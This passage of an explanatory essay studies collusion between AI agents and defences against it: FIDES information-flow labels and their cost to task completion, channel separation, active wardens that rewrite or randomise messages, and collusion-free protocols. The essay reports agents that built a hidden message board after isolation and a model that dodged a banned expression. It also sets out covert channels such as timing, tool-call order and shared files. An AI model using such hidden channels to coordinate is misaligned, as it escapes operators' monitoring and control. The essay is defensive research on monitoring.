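To limit exceptions, Costa and colleagues rank answers by how much information they can contain, from yes-or-no answers through choices from a fixed list to free text. A policy can let a yes-or-no answer through where it would block a sentence, because the answer reveals at most one bit. That limit applies to each answer, however, so 128 answers could reveal a whole password unless the operator also limits their number.

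Colluding agents could use a gap in the guarantee. It covers direct transfers of data but not what an observer can infer from differences in timing or from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee, but it would essentially forbid an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading a secret.

FIDES is designed to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads. Its design assumes that the model itself is trustworthy, so the tests don't show how well it would work against two agents trying to get round it. The results do give some idea of how much the system limits agents' ability to complete ordinary tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that agents running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed when nobody was attacking them.

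| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES keeps restricted data out of the agent's view until the agent needs it, which leaves it free to take more actions. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, made better use of this and completed 68% of the travel tasks, so current models might lose less. Some of the losses are deliberate, because several banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy exists to prevent. Most of the losses here came from rules about untrusted data, and rules about secrets could cause larger or smaller ones.

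Other designs control what passes between agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes multi-CaMeL, which sends trusted instructions through one channel and data from tools through another, so the data never enters the instructions that the receiving agent plans from. This protects an honest agent from hostile data. It offers less protection against a colluding sender, which could hide a message in the instructions if they are free text.

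Labels also help little when the agents aren't leaking anything confidential. The writing agent that marks the patches it wants approved reveals only its own preference, so labels wouldn't stop it. A fixed form or a rewriter would be the better defence.

### Active wardens and collusion-free protocols

Cryptographers call a monitor that changes messages an active warden. In the classical theory, a warden has a distortion budget, which limits how far it may alter a message. A warden that only reads messages has a budget of zero. A warden with a larger budget can destroy more hidden information but also does more harm to honest correspondents. The aggressive loan rewriter multiplied an applicant's expenses by twelve, which exceeds any sensible budget.

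An active warden may also forge messages, as the English secret police did with Mary's letter. Agents with public keys can guard against this. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* notes that the keys would let agents authenticate hidden messages, and that several proposals for governing AI agents would introduce them for legitimate reasons. Authentication doesn't stop the warden from destroying a hidden message by rewording the text, so rewording is still useful even if forgery fails.

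Some messages contain a random number, and a warden can completely remove any signal hidden in that number. Suppose an agent has to send a random digit and picks 7 as a signal. The warden adds another random digit and passes on only the last digit of the sum. Whatever the agent picked, the receiver is equally likely to see any digit from 0 to 9. This removes the signal but leaves the number as useful as before, because any random digit would do.

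Collusion-free protocols extend this idea to a whole exchange. They aim to give dishonest parties no way to coordinate beyond the inputs and outputs that the task allows. Either the rules must fully determine each message, or someone other than the sender must randomise it. Motwani and colleagues cite work on zero-knowledge proofs without steganography. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing why. The prover normally chooses random numbers for the proof and can hide a message in them.

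These protocols depend on an exact definition of a correct message, and nobody has one for a helpful code review. An operator can still apply the principle wherever a choice is arbitrary. If the three faults in the earlier report can be fixed in any order, the software can shuffle them and reduce the 2.58 bits their order could carry to zero. If the order matters, the agent has to choose it, so the capacity remains. Even under a perfect protocol, agents could still signal through the permitted outputs, as bidders in a collusion-free auction could with their bids.

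### Whether closed channels push agents elsewhere

One objection to these restrictions is that agents that can't communicate through the monitored channel may find another that nobody is watching. The operator would then lose messages it could read and be unaware of the ones that replaced them.

The attack on Hugging Face gives the objection some support, because OpenAI's agents built their message board after OpenAI had tried to isolate them. But nobody ran the same agents with an open, monitored channel to see whether they would still build it. The DeepMind experiment doesn't test the objection either, since its agents had open channels throughout. The model that wrote "S/D" in place of a banned expression changed its behaviour because of a restriction, but it kept writing in the same text.

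The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that some agents will use an unguarded channel if it helps them with their task. It is unknown whether restrictions make this more likely. Researchers could test this by giving the same agents the same task, letting them communicate in free text, through a fixed form or not at all, and secretly recording a shared file left available to them. If agents with a fixed form used the file more than agents with free text, that would directly support the objection.

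Even on the narrower claim, an operator should close or record shared files, logs and unneeded network connections before narrowing the messages, because a form that allows one bit protects very little if both agents can write to the same folder. The operator also has to leave enough room for the work. If the reviewing agent needs to explain a fault that the form has no box for, even an honest agent has a reason to look for another way to report it. A free-text box that goes to a person, or to an agent that hasn't seen the secret, would meet that need without reopening the channel between the original two.
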